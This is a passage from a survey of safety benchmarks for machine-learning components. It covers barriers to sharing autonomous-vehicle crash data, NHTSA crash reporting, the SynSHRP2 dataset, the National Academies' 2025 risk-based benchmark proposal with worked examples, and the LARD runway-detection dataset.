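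Liability worried the interviewees more. One said that many rare events are "technically illegal actions by drivers", such as using a phone at the wheel. Publishing the recordings would raise the question of who was to blame, and customers might then refuse to let the company record them. Interviewees also felt that owning more data makes a company more responsible for improving its cars. A lawyer suing after a crash could presumably use evidence that the company had already recorded the same failure. But Sandhaus and colleagues give no example of a lawsuit whose outcome depended on shared data, so it is unclear how much this fear deters companies.

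### Commercial secrecy

Sandhaus and colleagues attribute the lack of sharing mainly to commercial secrecy, which they describe as two barriers. One is that crash data, and even the choice of what to label in them, reveal how a company improves its models. One interviewee's team had noticed that a rider hit by a car usually ends up lying on the road, so it used the sight of a person on the ground to identify serious collisions with cyclists and motorcyclists. A rival who saw the labels would learn this method without having to develop it.

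Recordings can also come from sensors and software that the company has not released. Above all, a collection of dangerous moments shows which situations the company's cars handle badly. One interviewee described working out why a model had failed on certain images, adding similar images to the training set and testing again. Because it would focus on the model's failures, a test set built this way would make an excellent public benchmark but would also be embarrassing to publish.

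The other barrier is that the interviewees regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than a public good. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem is the first to reach the market. Another observed that every company seems to hope it has the only dataset with all the secrets. Some interviewees recognized that keeping data private wastes effort. One described automated cars from different companies recording the same streets in the San Francisco Bay Area over and over. Everyone might gain from a common pool, but the first company to contribute would help its rivals and get nothing back.

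Sandhaus and colleagues cite Volvo's decision to let other carmakers use its patented seat belt as a precedent for sharing safety data. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because patents are public and Volvo therefore gave up royalties but no secrets. Sharing the belt also did not reveal faults in Volvo's cars.

The barriers are also less new than Sandhaus and colleagues claim, since their own review of earlier work lists intellectual property among the known obstacles. The interviews add detail about what sharing the data would reveal. Twelve participants are too few to show how common these views are, the interviews reflect a Western viewpoint, and the researchers did not watch anyone at work. Sandhaus and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree to an interview may be more open than their coworkers. If so, the industry as a whole is even more secretive than the study suggests.

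### Proposed remedies

Sandhaus and colleagues propose that companies describe crash-prone situations in a common simulator, where rivals could test their own software, without sharing the recordings. Companies would have a reason to take part because they would help shape the standards by which regulators and investors judge them. This is probably the most promising of the proposals for building a benchmark, but it suits controllers better than object detectors, because a simulator can reproduce a cyclist's position much more easily than the glare that hid the cyclist from the camera.

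Universities could also act as intermediaries, receiving limited data for a specific safety purpose and publishing them to a proper standard. Several interviewees said they would share more readily with academics, because this would help their companies' reputation and expose less to competitors. The universities would have to refuse any agreement that prevented them from publishing adequate data. Governments could separate the safety knowledge that companies must share from the design knowledge they may keep, and help pay for preparing the data. The paper does not specify where to draw this line, which is difficult because a list of failures contains both kinds of knowledge.

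Some companies are trying federated learning, training a shared model on their separate datasets without handing the data over. One interviewee credited it with improvements of 30 to 40 percent in healthcare, but the paper cites no study for the figure. Federated learning may well produce safer models, but it does not create a public test set, so outsiders still could not compare methods.

### What researchers use instead

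In the meantime, academic researchers have to make do with substitutes. Sandhaus and colleagues sort these by source and by how researchers obtain dangerous events from them:

| Source | Looking for events in advance | Finding events afterwards | Enriching existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about automated cars | event-recorder data in future, but only by court order | company crash reports, police and news reports, crowdsourced lists | adding details such as location |
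| Human-driven cars with dashcams | picking out near-crashes with a classifier | not possible with single-camera video | modelling how drivers behave; taking difficult objects from video |
| Automated test vehicles | no real-world dataset | no real-world dataset | adding labels or scenes to driving datasets |
| Simulators | designing scenarios by hand, with strange objects or bad weather | collecting simulated crashes, including ones that an algorithm searches for | generating variations on real events |

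The table's gaps are in its most important row, which covers automated cars' own crashes and near-crashes. Researchers have partly filled the third column, for example with CODA, a collection of real road images with unusual objects. Abbaspour and colleagues describe another substitute, Adver-City, which uses a simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog.

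Companies can collect the data that public datasets lack. They can instruct cars already on the road to record a particular situation, such as overtaking in a tunnel, save every moment when a driver takes over, and stage accidents. None of the twelve interviewees reported using outside safety-critical data to design a system. They used public datasets for publicity, training and comparing algorithms.

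### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes since 2021. The current version of the rule, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving within their operational domain, and driver-assistance systems that control steering and speed while the driver watches the road.

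Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, as described on the agency's web page, a company named in the order must report a crash if either kind of system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing.

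These reports are due within five days. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, for example when the damage probably exceeds $1,000, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). The previous version of the order covered every crash of an automated driving system and gave companies one day to report the most serious ones. Partly because of these changes, NHTSA's estimate of the annual paperwork fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

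NHTSA publishes the reports as a table that gives the make and model of the vehicle, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and a written account of the crash. The table has no camera images or laser scans, so a developer cannot train or test a pedestrian detector on it. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three of the fields: the version of the automation system, the written account, and whether the car was inside its operational domain. A benchmark for operational-domain detectors needs the last of these as its label.

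Researchers cannot calculate crash rates for different scenarios from the table either, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. A company whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes than one that learns of them from customers, and NHTSA warns against treating the reports as statistically representative. The order does not cover near-crashes. This is reasonable because the order is meant to alert NHTSA to possible defects so that it can investigate them.

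California has its own crash form, OL 316. Sandhaus and colleagues reproduce a completed one from a 2021 crash of a Cruise car, with spaces for the date, time, injuries and property damage. They therefore seem too harsh when they write that such forms provide at most information like crashes per mile. But the form is still a text document, with the same limits as the federal table. They report that European rules require event data recorders, or "black boxes", in cars with higher levels of automation. These do not record detailed information about the location, path, time or circumstances of an event, and outsiders will need a court order to get the data.

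Recent US policy does not clearly favour more disclosure. NHTSA planned to make its crash-reporting order permanent, according to *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* on the legal news site Mondaq, and in May 2026 it sought a three-year extension of the reporting. In June it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later the Department of Transportation announced a three-year partnership with an industry consortium to gather data and create a national safety standard. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the partnership's budget at $5 million, about 3 percent of what SHRP 2 cost.

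### SynSHRP2: redrawing the people and cars

Shi and colleagues at Virginia Tech created SynSHRP2 to publish part of SHRP 2 without identifying anyone. The dataset covers 1,874 crashes and 6,924 near-crashes. Each event has five still images from the front camera, taken five seconds before the event, at its start, when the driver reacts, at impact and at the end. The dataset also includes the car's speed, acceleration, braking and lane position, labels for event type and severity, and a description written by trained staff.

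The images are partly synthetic. Software first increases the resolution of the original frame and assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Parts that cannot identify anyone stay unchanged. Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, redraws the rest, such as vehicles and pedestrians. One add-on network specifies where each object belongs, and another supplies a line sketch so that the new object faces the same way as the old one. A third add-on supplies the finished picture of the impact as a reference, to keep the objects consistent across frames. The software then crops out the timestamp and the car's bonnet.

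The add-ons matter a great deal. Without the sketch, the model drew the front of a car where the original showed the rear, so a car ahead would look like an oncoming one. In another test, Shi and colleagues relied on a detailed written description of the scene, and the model changed the direction of the road, added a car and put traffic lights in the wrong places with the wrong colours.

The full method preserves the road layout, the traffic signals, and the position and direction of each road user, but not the real appearance of the things a detector has to find. If a pedestrian was hard to see because of a dark coat against a dark hedge, the redrawn pedestrian may be easy to see. If a detector misses a redrawn pedestrian, the image generator may have caused the miss. Five stills also cannot show how long a miss would last. The evidence for the method is a set of side-by-side examples. Shi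 and colleagues do not measure how often a redrawn scene is wrong, or whether someone who knew about a crash could still recognise it.

Many of the crashes are also mild. Of the 1,874 crashes, 777 are minor and 183 are police-reportable. The other 914 are in either the most severe class or the mildest, "low-risk tire strikes", and most are presumably tyre strikes.

Shi and colleagues set two benchmark tasks. The first is to classify an event from five seconds of speed and acceleration data. The best of six programs got the severity right 87.8 percent of the time. However, 78.7 percent of the events are near-crashes, so a program that always answered "near-crash" would be right that often. When each of the five severity classes counts equally, the best score drops to 58.4 percent. For the 16 types of conflict, such as those with a merging vehicle or a pedestrian, the best equally weighted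 score is 21.1 percent. Half of the data come from after the impact, so even a perfect score would not show that a program could give a warning in time.

In the second task, models that handle both images and text describe the event. The prompt already gives the event's severity and the type of conflict, so the score does not measure whether a model can detect danger without this information.

Neither task tests an object detector or a controller. Even if someone added such a task, a test set with a fifth of the events would have only about 13 cyclist incidents, and a component that handled all 13 correctly could still have a failure rate of one in five. SynSHRP2 is still useful as a record of how dangerous situations develop on ordinary roads, but because people were driving, it doesn't show the mistakes that an automated car will make and people do not.

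### Driving datasets from companies

Companies publish some driving data. The Waymo Open Dataset contains camera and laser-scanner recordings with three-dimensional object labels. Earlier reviews cited by Sandhaus and colleagues found that the industry's shared datasets consist mostly of everyday driving. Abbaspour and colleagues describe more specialised releases between 2024 and 2026, such as MAN TruckScenes, which provides long-range radar coverage all around a heavy truck.

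New sensors and vehicle types are valuable for training an object detector but do much less to address the shortage of crash data, because ordinary driving yields only about one police-reported crash per 304,000 miles. A company would help more by releasing a few hundred minutes of dangerous situations from its private recordings than another thousand hours chosen at random. The licence also matters, because a dataset that only academics may use can support a published comparison but not a manufacturer's own development work.

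Companies already select the dangerous minutes of their driving recordings for their own use, in a process the industry calls a data flywheel. Software flags likely mistakes in the recordings, people correct the labels, and engineers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. Waymo uses a "critic" model to find poor driving in its recordings, then feeds these cases into a simulator. Large companies therefore already pay for the search for rare events, which is among the most expensive steps in building a safety benchmark.

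Some companies release models instead of data. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, for example, is a suite of open models intended to help others develop automated driving. Developers can learn from such models, but the models don't give them an independent set of cases for measuring how often their own components fail.

### Aviation and medicine

Sandhaus and colleagues cite aviation and healthcare as fields that share safety data better than automated driving does. Aviation has non-punitive incident reporting, with standard formats and clear rules for handling reports. It has also moved from reading black boxes after accidents to monitoring flight data routinely. Healthcare has clinical data registries and adverse-event reporting systems, which are meant to balance patients' privacy against the need to learn from mistakes.

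The rarity of accidents is at least as much of a problem in aviation as on the road, and collecting data on incidents is one way to cope with it. Rarity is less of a problem for many medical complications, because a registry covering enough hospitals can gather many cases. Expert time is expensive in both fields. But a pilot or a doctor usually knows that something went wrong and can describe it, whereas engineers may have to search an automated car's recordings to discover that it failed to detect a cyclist.

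Privacy matters most in medicine, but liability affects both medicine and automated driving. Non-punitive reporting deals with liability by protecting the individual who admits a mistake. This is difficult to copy for automated cars because a driverless car has no driver to protect. The protection would have to go to the company, and excusing a company from the consequences of its crashes is much harder to justify than excusing a pilot who admits a mistake.

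Of the reasons for keeping crash data private, commercial secrecy probably applies least to airlines. They buy their aircraft from manufacturers and compete mainly on routes and fares, so an incident report reveals little that a rival could use. Automated-driving companies compete on the driving itself, so their crash data could reveal more. Companies that sell learned components for aviation or medicine are likely to be similarly reluctant to share data. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays has a strong reason to keep quiet about the tumours it missed. A good reporting culture does not guarantee test data for such components either. In aviation, for instance, LARD, a public dataset for detecting runways from an approaching aircraft, consists largely of simulated images.

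## The National Academies' 2025 proposal for safety benchmarks

To turn released crash recordings into a benchmark, someone would still have to decide which situations to include, how much each kind of failure matters and how low the risk must be. The National Academies, private institutions that advise the United States on science, engineering and medicine, outlined a way to make these decisions in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, released in October 2025.

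George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee that wrote the proposal. The National Academies list ten members who served to the end, eight from universities and one each from IBM and Microsoft. None came from a carmaker, an aircraft manufacturer or a regulator. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the study.

The National Academies' published terms for the study allowed findings and conclusions but no recommendations, so the benchmark proposal appears as one of ten "research gaps". The specification is three sentences long and includes no formula, worked example or sample dataset, so others have to work out what it would require in practice.

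### The specification

Under the National Academies' proposal, benchmark makers would divide the task into scenarios and state the severity of each, meaning how much harm a failure could cause there. They would also supply a range of probability distributions over the scenarios. Each distribution gives the share of operation that falls into each scenario, which would differ, for example, between a delivery van and a night taxi in the same city. Developers would then train the component until its risk, the product of harm and probability, was below a chosen tolerance under every distribution in the range.

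The committee did not write this as a formula. One way to do so, in notation that is not the committee's, is

Σₛ p(s) × e(s) × h(s) ≤ τ, for every mix p in the allowed set P.

Here p(s) is the share of scenario s in the mix, e(s) is the component's failure rate in that scenario, h(s) is the severity and τ is the tolerance. Splitting the committee's "probability" into a share and a failure rate is an interpretation, but the proposal is hard to read any other way, because training can change how often a detector misses pedestrians but not how often the car meets them.

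### A worked example

Suppose that a car's pedestrian and vehicle detector has only three scenarios. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Severity | Failure rate | Share in mix 1 | Share in mix 2 | Risk in mix 1 | Risk in mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following traffic by day | 1 | 0.001 | 90% | 70% | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |
| Merging onto a motorway | 10 | 0.001 | 9% | 20% | 0.0009 | 0.0020 |
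| Turning across a pedestrian crossing at night | 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| Total | | | 100% | 100% | 0.0118 | 0.1027 |

When the mix changes from the first to the second, the detector's accuracy falls only from 99.89 to 99.81 percent, but its risk rises almost ninefold. Nearly all of the increase comes from night turns.

With a tolerance of 0.02, the detector passes under the first mix and fails under the second. To pass under both, it must cut its failure rate in night turns to 0.00173 or less, about a sixth of its present rate. That improvement would raise its accuracy under the first mix by less than 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice on a public ranking.

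Ranking by accuracy can place the more dangerous component first. A second detector might fail half as often as the original in daytime traffic (0.0005) but twice as often in night turns (0.02). Under the first mix, its accuracy would be 99.93 percent, compared with 99.89 for the original, but its risk would be 0.0214, almost twice the original's.

### Average error, cost-sensitive learning and robust learning

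Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over the whole training set, and the ImageNet contest likewise scored entries on average error. The National Academies explain that this approach produces more errors in rare cases in exchange for fewer in common ones. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a committee member and machine-learning researcher, as saying that researchers in his field have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the risk is high.

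The proposal combines two existing branches of machine learning, each of which departs from average error in one way. In the table, p₀ is the mix in the training data.

| Approach | What training tries to make small |
|---|---|
| Average error | Σₛ p₀(s) × e(s) |
| Cost-sensitive learning | Σₛ p₀(s) × e(s) × h(s) |
| Distributionally robust learning, applied to scenarios | the largest value of Σₛ p(s) × e(s) for any mix p in P |
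| The National Academies' proposal | the largest value of Σₛ p(s) × e(s) × h(s) for any mix p in P, until it is below τ |

In cost-sensitive learning, developers weight each error by the harm it does, so that a missed pedestrian in a night turn counts a hundred times as much as a failure in daytime traffic. This would correct the ranking of the two detectors above. But it would not protect against a change in the mix of driving conditions, because the weights are still based on night turns making up 1 percent of driving.

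Distributionally robust learning deals with the changing mix of situations. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game in which a controller tries to minimise a loss while an adversary tries to maximise it. The adversary may stand for nature, an attacker or a shift in the data. Expected performance is a weak guide when unlikely situations account for most of the harm. The paper makes this point about software that routes vehicles or balances power grids, but it applies equally to a detector. The National Academies call their proposal related to this field and note that further work is needed to fit robust learning into a risk framework. Robust learning seems to lack the severities and the tolerance that such a framework needs.

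The tolerance would change how people use a benchmark. ImageNet had no pass mark, so even a gain of a tenth of a point counted. Under the proposal, a component passes or fails, and once it has passed, improving its performance in easy scenarios brings no reward.

The protection against distribution shift covers only changes in the shares of the listed scenarios. It assumes that the failure rate within each scenario stays constant. If cyclists start using a new kind of light that confuses the detector, the detector will fail more often in night turns even though the mix of scenarios hasn't changed. Dividing scenarios more finely helps, but each new scenario needs its own data.

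### One specification for five kinds of component

The National Academies call for benchmarks for all five kinds of component but give only this one general specification. Their advice on each kind is in separate passages about collecting data.

The specification fits an object detector best. A controller's actions affect the mix of situations it faces, because a controller that brakes late will face more emergencies than one that brakes early. The benchmark's makers would have to specify each test's starting situation and let the controller's actions determine the rest.

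Nobody can fully list the scenarios for a novelty detector, because its purpose is to catch what the designers did not foresee. The National Academies acknowledge that the detector's measured error rate is valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. The committee asks for user-modelling benchmarks, although the study's preface puts a deep treatment of the human role outside its scope.

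### Writing the scenario catalogue

The scenarios would come from a "scenario catalog", which divides the operational domain into an exhaustive set of situations. Entries for a car might include a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto an expressway, with details such as the weather and the presence of parked vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The committee notes that such a catalog is easier to build for an industrial robot or a warehouse vehicle, whose surroundings are fairly predictable.

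An exhaustive catalogue of driving scenarios would be hard to build. Twenty manoeuvres, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four kinds of road user already make 1,200 combinations, and somebody still has to think of the right manoeuvres. Some dangerous scenarios are easy to think of, though. Dai and colleagues cite a Waymo recall disclosed in December 2025 over software that could cause its cars to pass stopped school buses. Any catalogue for American streets should include a stopped school bus, and a separate failure rate for that scenario could expose a fault that an average over all driving would hide.

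The committee suggests having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. The overlap between teams can also be used to estimate roughly how much they all missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If two teams each list 100 scenarios and 80 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 80 = 125. The two lists together contain 120, so about five scenarios are on neither. The estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that every scenario is equally easy to think of. Engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the number of missing scenarios is probably higher.

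The committee also wants the catalogue to include adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an object or image to fool the component. This could make the tolerance very hard to meet. The committee reports that the best accuracy on RobustBench, a public test of resistance to such attacks, was not much above 70 percent. If attacks with a severity of 100 made up one situation in a thousand and the detector failed in 30 percent of them, they would add 0.03 to the risk, which is more than the tolerance in the example. Attacks also have no natural frequency to use in the mix, because an attacker can choose when and how often to strike.

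### Choosing the range of mixes

The range of mixes is harder to justify than the list of scenarios. The benchmark specification assumes bounds on the distribution shift that a system will meet, but the National Academies' research agenda lists as an open question whether anyone can develop a method for setting such bounds.

One cautious choice is to allow every possible mix, including those in which a single scenario makes up all of the operation. Risk is a weighted average of e(s) × h(s), so the worst mix is then the one that consists entirely of the worst scenario. The requirement becomes

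e(s) × h(s) ≤ τ, for every scenario s.

In the example, the permitted failure rate in night turns drops from 0.00173 to 0.0002, while the detector may fail in up to 2 percent of daytime situations. Nobody has to estimate frequencies, but the detector has to be safe enough for a car that only turns across crossings at night.

The National Academies concede that a single model that is robust to everything may be extremely conservative and therefore perform poorly. Developers can usually make a detector miss fewer pedestrians by letting it report them on weaker evidence, but the detector would then raise more false alarms, and the car would brake for shadows. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would pass a benchmark that counted only missed pedestrians. Because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, the benchmark should count false alarms as failures too, with their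 own severity.

The committee proposes combining robustness with real-time adaptation, by mixing several models or switching between them. Suppose a night model fails in 0.1 percent of night turns, and the car wrongly stays with its ordinary model in 5 percent of them. The overall failure rate in night turns is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145, low enough to pass under both of the original mixes. The switch can therefore be much less reliable than the system as a whole. This calculation underestimates the failure rate if the car tends to pick the wrong model in the scenes where the ordinary model does worst. A benchmark for adaptive methods would also have to present its cases in a realistic order, with the mix changing over time, because a shuffled test set has no such changes for a component to adapt to.

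An older remedy from safety engineering is to shrink the operational domain. Frueh quotes Pappas as saying that the safety-critical community restricts the domain to reach a given level of safety, while machine-learning researchers aim for a model that works in all environments. If the car in the example were barred from driving at night, its risk would be at most 0.01 under any mix of the other two scenarios, and it would pass without retraining. However, the car would be less useful and would need a reliable operational-domain detector to enforce the rule.

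Somebody also needs the authority to set the range and the tolerance. A company choosing its own range would have an incentive to make it narrow. The National Academies report that each sector already has regulators and risk-management standards, so a benchmark's makers could take a tolerance from those. But these arrangements differ considerably between sectors. In the US, the aviation regulator generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. The makers of a public benchmark could at least publish their choices so that others can dispute them.

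### Severity belongs to the whole system

A detector that misses a pedestrian for half a second may cause no harm in a slow car whose radar can brake independently, but the same failure may be fatal in a faster car without radar. Severity therefore depends on the rest of the system as well as on the detector and the scenario. To be useful in the formula, h(s) has to be the expected harm from a failure, taking into account the chance that the rest of the system corrects it in time.

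Estimating this requires what the National Academies call application-centric evaluation, which tests the integrated system in the setting where it will operate. They contrast it with learner-centric evaluation, which tests a model on its own. They describe application-centric methods for machine learning as largely "a green field", so the proposal depends on methods that, by their own account, are mostly undeveloped.

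The best reply is probably to report the component's failure rate in each scenario instead of a single risk figure. An engineer who knows the car's speed, brakes and backup sensors could then choose severities and a range of scenario mixes that suit the car, and recalculate the risk without repeating the tests. For public comparisons, the benchmark's makers could define a standard car with a fixed speed and braking distance. This would put methods on equal terms, but their risk figures would apply only to the standard car.

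Scoring severity also involves a value judgment. A scale of 1, 10 and 100 implies that a hundred of the mildest harms are as bad as one of the worst. Someone who thinks that no number of dented bumpers equals a death would want a separate tolerance for deadly failures. The terms of the study included the question of how people can quantify and measure the cost of machine-learning failures, but the benchmark passage is written as if somebody has already done so.

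### Data for rare and severe scenarios

Each scenario needs enough test cases to demonstrate its permitted failure rate. If every mix of scenarios is allowed, that rate is τ/h(s), and by the 3/n rule, demonstrating it takes about 3 × h(s)/τ tests without a failure. In the example, this is 150 tests in daytime traffic, 1,500 merges and 15,000 night turns. The number of tests depends only on severity, but rarer cases are harder to find. If night turns are 1 percent of all situations, random recording would have to cover 1.5 million situations to collect 15,000 of them.

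A long catalogue also raises the number of cases needed for each scenario. If testers check each of 1,000 scenarios at 95 percent confidence, some of the bounds could easily be wrong by chance. To be 95 percent confident in all 1,000 bounds at once, they would need about 9.9/e cases per scenario instead of 3/e, or a little more than three times as many.

The National Academies also suggest estimating how much training data is needed to reach a target accuracy by plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves with the amount of data. Suppose that the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Cutting failures in night turns from 0.01 to 0.00173 would then take about 33 times as many examples of night turns, and cutting them to 0.0002 would take 2,500 times as many. Whether the project is affordable can therefore depend on the choice of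 range.

One advantage of the proposal is that the test set does not have to resemble ordinary driving, because the formula supplies the frequencies separately. Its makers can deliberately collect 15,000 night turns and only 150 cases of daytime traffic. Frueh reports that Dietterich sees a problem with current training data, which are often a by-product of ordinary business processes, collected without regard to where the system will operate.

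Existing driving datasets would need considerable work to meet the proposed specification. Abbaspour and colleagues checked three of the best known, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, against the properties that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles, sets out for safe datasets. All three datasets had good documentation of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial documentation of completeness and representativeness, the properties that a scenario catalogue and a range of mixes depend on most.

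### Responses since publication

Published reactions have been few. Gaulin summarised the findings for laboratory managers in *National Academies Report Calls for Stronger Machine Learning Safety Standards*. In the 2025 talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich asked whether methods such as novelty detection and near-miss detection could help operators keep a system safe. If they can, the harm from a component's failure also depends on the organisation operating the system, which makes it even harder to assign a fixed severity to failures in a public dataset.

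The most substantial response is *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a policy paper published in March 2026 for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank. Carchidi agrees with the National Academies that statistical learning alone cannot achieve the reliability that safety-critical systems need. He doubts that better benchmark scores lead to guarantees. In his view, a guarantee requires at least that a model's outputs are accurate and that the same input always gives the same output.

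Most of his evidence concerns language models. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, solved 97.8 percent of a set of block-stacking puzzles but only 23.63 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional rule-based planning program, solved them all. In another experiment, changing the single character that separated the examples in a prompt moved GPT-4o's score on a general-knowledge test by as much as 45.6 percent.

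The figures are weak evidence about today's pedestrian detectors because they come from older models and the National Academies did not focus on chatbots. The puzzle result also supports the proposal, since short and long puzzles are in effect two scenarios, and reporting them separately revealed the weakness. Fast Downward can be perfect because its puzzles come with a complete set of rules. Nobody has written such rules for what a pedestrian looks like, and the National Academies say it is unclear how to formally specify that an image contains a car.

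Carchidi's general doubt still applies. Passing the proposed benchmark shows, with a stated level of confidence, that a component's risk is tolerable for the listed scenarios and the chosen mixes. This is far more useful than an average score, but it does not guarantee that the risk is tolerable in a scenario nobody listed.

Carchidi and the committee disagree more sharply about imperfect components. Carchidi calls it a "nonstarter" to use a learned component in a safety-critical system if its error rate is above what engineers traditionally expect. The committee expects learned components to fall short of that standard and wants the rest of the system to compensate, which is more practical as long as the backups fail independently. If Carchidi were right, a benchmark for today's components would have little purpose, since none of them could meet the traditional standard.

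His remedy is research on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned models with explicit rules. He proposes that the US government coordinate about $1.5 billion of investment in it over five years. A working group would set an agenda for new evaluation metrics and determine whether the chosen applications need new datasets. These proposals are not funded. No funder seems to have publicly announced money to build the benchmarks the National Academies described, though unpublicised work may be under way.

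Suitable data were still scarce months after the report came out. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review from September, lists several public datasets but finds that detailed field-test data are still often proprietary, and it calls for more sharing between industry and universities. Its analysis of automated cars in California uses each manufacturer's monthly totals of miles driven and of disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. These totals cannot be broken down by scenario, so they do not provide the failure rates or scenario mixes that the proposed benchmarks would need.

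## LARD: a runway-detection benchmark for supervised learning

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset of mostly simulated images for training and testing programs that detect the runway from an approaching aircraft. Its operational domain, the set of conditions it should cover, was defined before the images were generated, so anyone can check the dataset against it. This check isn't possible for ImageNet, which has no operational domain.

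### The detector's place in a landing system

LARD covers only the runway detector, the first of three stages in a system that calculates an aircraft's position from a camera in its nose. The detector draws a box around the runway. The system crops the image to that box, and a second learned component locates the runway's four corners. The last stage needs no machine learning. It uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners' known real-world coordinates and their locations in the image. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) takes this three-stage design from the company Daedalean.

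An error by the detector affects every later stage. If it draws its box around a motorway, the next stage will look for runway corners there. If the box cuts off one end of the runway, two corners are missing. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore ask for a box that contains the whole runway with a margin on every side, in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*.

### The first version and its faults

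Airliners can already land themselves, but *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2025) explains that the current equipment is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour, so it is only suitable for bad weather. In good visibility, the pilot still has to see the runway at a set distance. If airliners one day fly with a single pilot, that pilot may be too busy to do everything a landing requires. *LARD* also notes that most accidents to non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather, often because of human error. A detector that works only in clear daylight could therefore be useful.

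Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the engineering company Scalian built LARD and released it in 2023 because they had found no public set of runway images taken from the front of an aircraft. Academic work mostly used satellite pictures, which show runways from above. Daedalean had published reports with the American and European regulators on its runway detector, but had released neither the networks nor the training images.

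The training set had 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports. All came from Google Earth Studio, which lays satellite photographs over a 3D terrain model. The test set had 2,221 images from the same program, showing 79 runways at 40 airports, and 103 frames from real landing videos. The team found the videos online, got permission to use them and marked the runways by hand.

Four of the people who made this version also worked on its successor, and Bougacha and colleagues openly describe the earlier version's faults. It covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80 percent of commercial air traffic. Its position sampling produced unrealistic landings. All its images came from Google Earth, where some of the imagery is distorted, so a detector could learn features of that imagery instead of the appearance of real runways.

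### Version 2: from a written domain to labelled images

The second version was released in March 2026, and its partners include the defence agency DGA and the electronics company Thales. It begins with ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation. Distances are measured to the threshold, the line that marks the start of the runway.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance before the threshold | 6,000 to 280 m |
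| Sideways angle from the centreline | 3° either way |
| Angle of the descent path | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch (nose down or up) | 15° down to 5° up |
| Yaw (heading relative to the runway) | 24° either way beyond 2,500 m, then 18.5° |
| Roll (bank) | 30° either way beyond 4,500 m, 15° from there to 2,500 m, then 10° |

The domain ends 280 metres before the threshold, where an aircraft on a normal 3-degree descent is still about 30 metres above the ground, so it leaves out the touchdown. It is also limited to clear daylight and runways with a "piano", the row of white stripes just past the threshold.

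This domain is broader than the old one in most respects, although Bougacha and colleagues describe it as tighter. A component that works throughout it has passed a harder test. Among the angles, only the sideways angle is more tightly limited than before, when it could reach 4 degrees. The old domain limited the descent angle to between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and yaw and roll to at most 10 degrees.

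**Choosing the poses.** The distances in the table form three segments. For each runway, the generator picks ten random poses (combinations of position and orientation) in each segment. It draws every quantity uniformly from its range, so a steep, banked approach is as likely as an ordinary one. If the five angles vary independently, only one pose in 32 has all of them in the middle half of their ranges. Uniform sampling covers the domain well but does not imitate real approaches, most of which stay close to the ideal path. A detector's average score on these images is therefore not its expected score in service. The old version, which drew poses from a bell curve around the middle of each range, was arguably more realistic in this respect. Users can correct the problem by supplying the generator with recorded flight paths.

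A text file stores each aircraft pose with a date and time, and five programs each render the view from that pose. Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps use satellite photographs, while the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator build the scene from three-dimensional models. Because the pose stays the same, users can measure how much a detector depends on the look of the image.

The labels also come from geometry. The generator can calculate where a runway's corners appear in the image from the coordinates of the corners and the camera. But the corner coordinates in the open database are usually wrong by a few metres, and the five programs put the same runway in slightly different places. Bougacha and colleagues say that an error of a few metres at a corner makes a label unusable.

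They therefore measured the corners again in each program. They placed a camera directly above every threshold, facing straight down, and discarded pictures in which the runway or its markings were not visible. They labelled the piano markings by hand in 500 pictures and trained an object detector to find them in the rest. The bottom corners of the detector's box are the corners of the runway, and they used the camera's known height to convert these back to coordinates. After this, labelling all the images from one program takes a few minutes.

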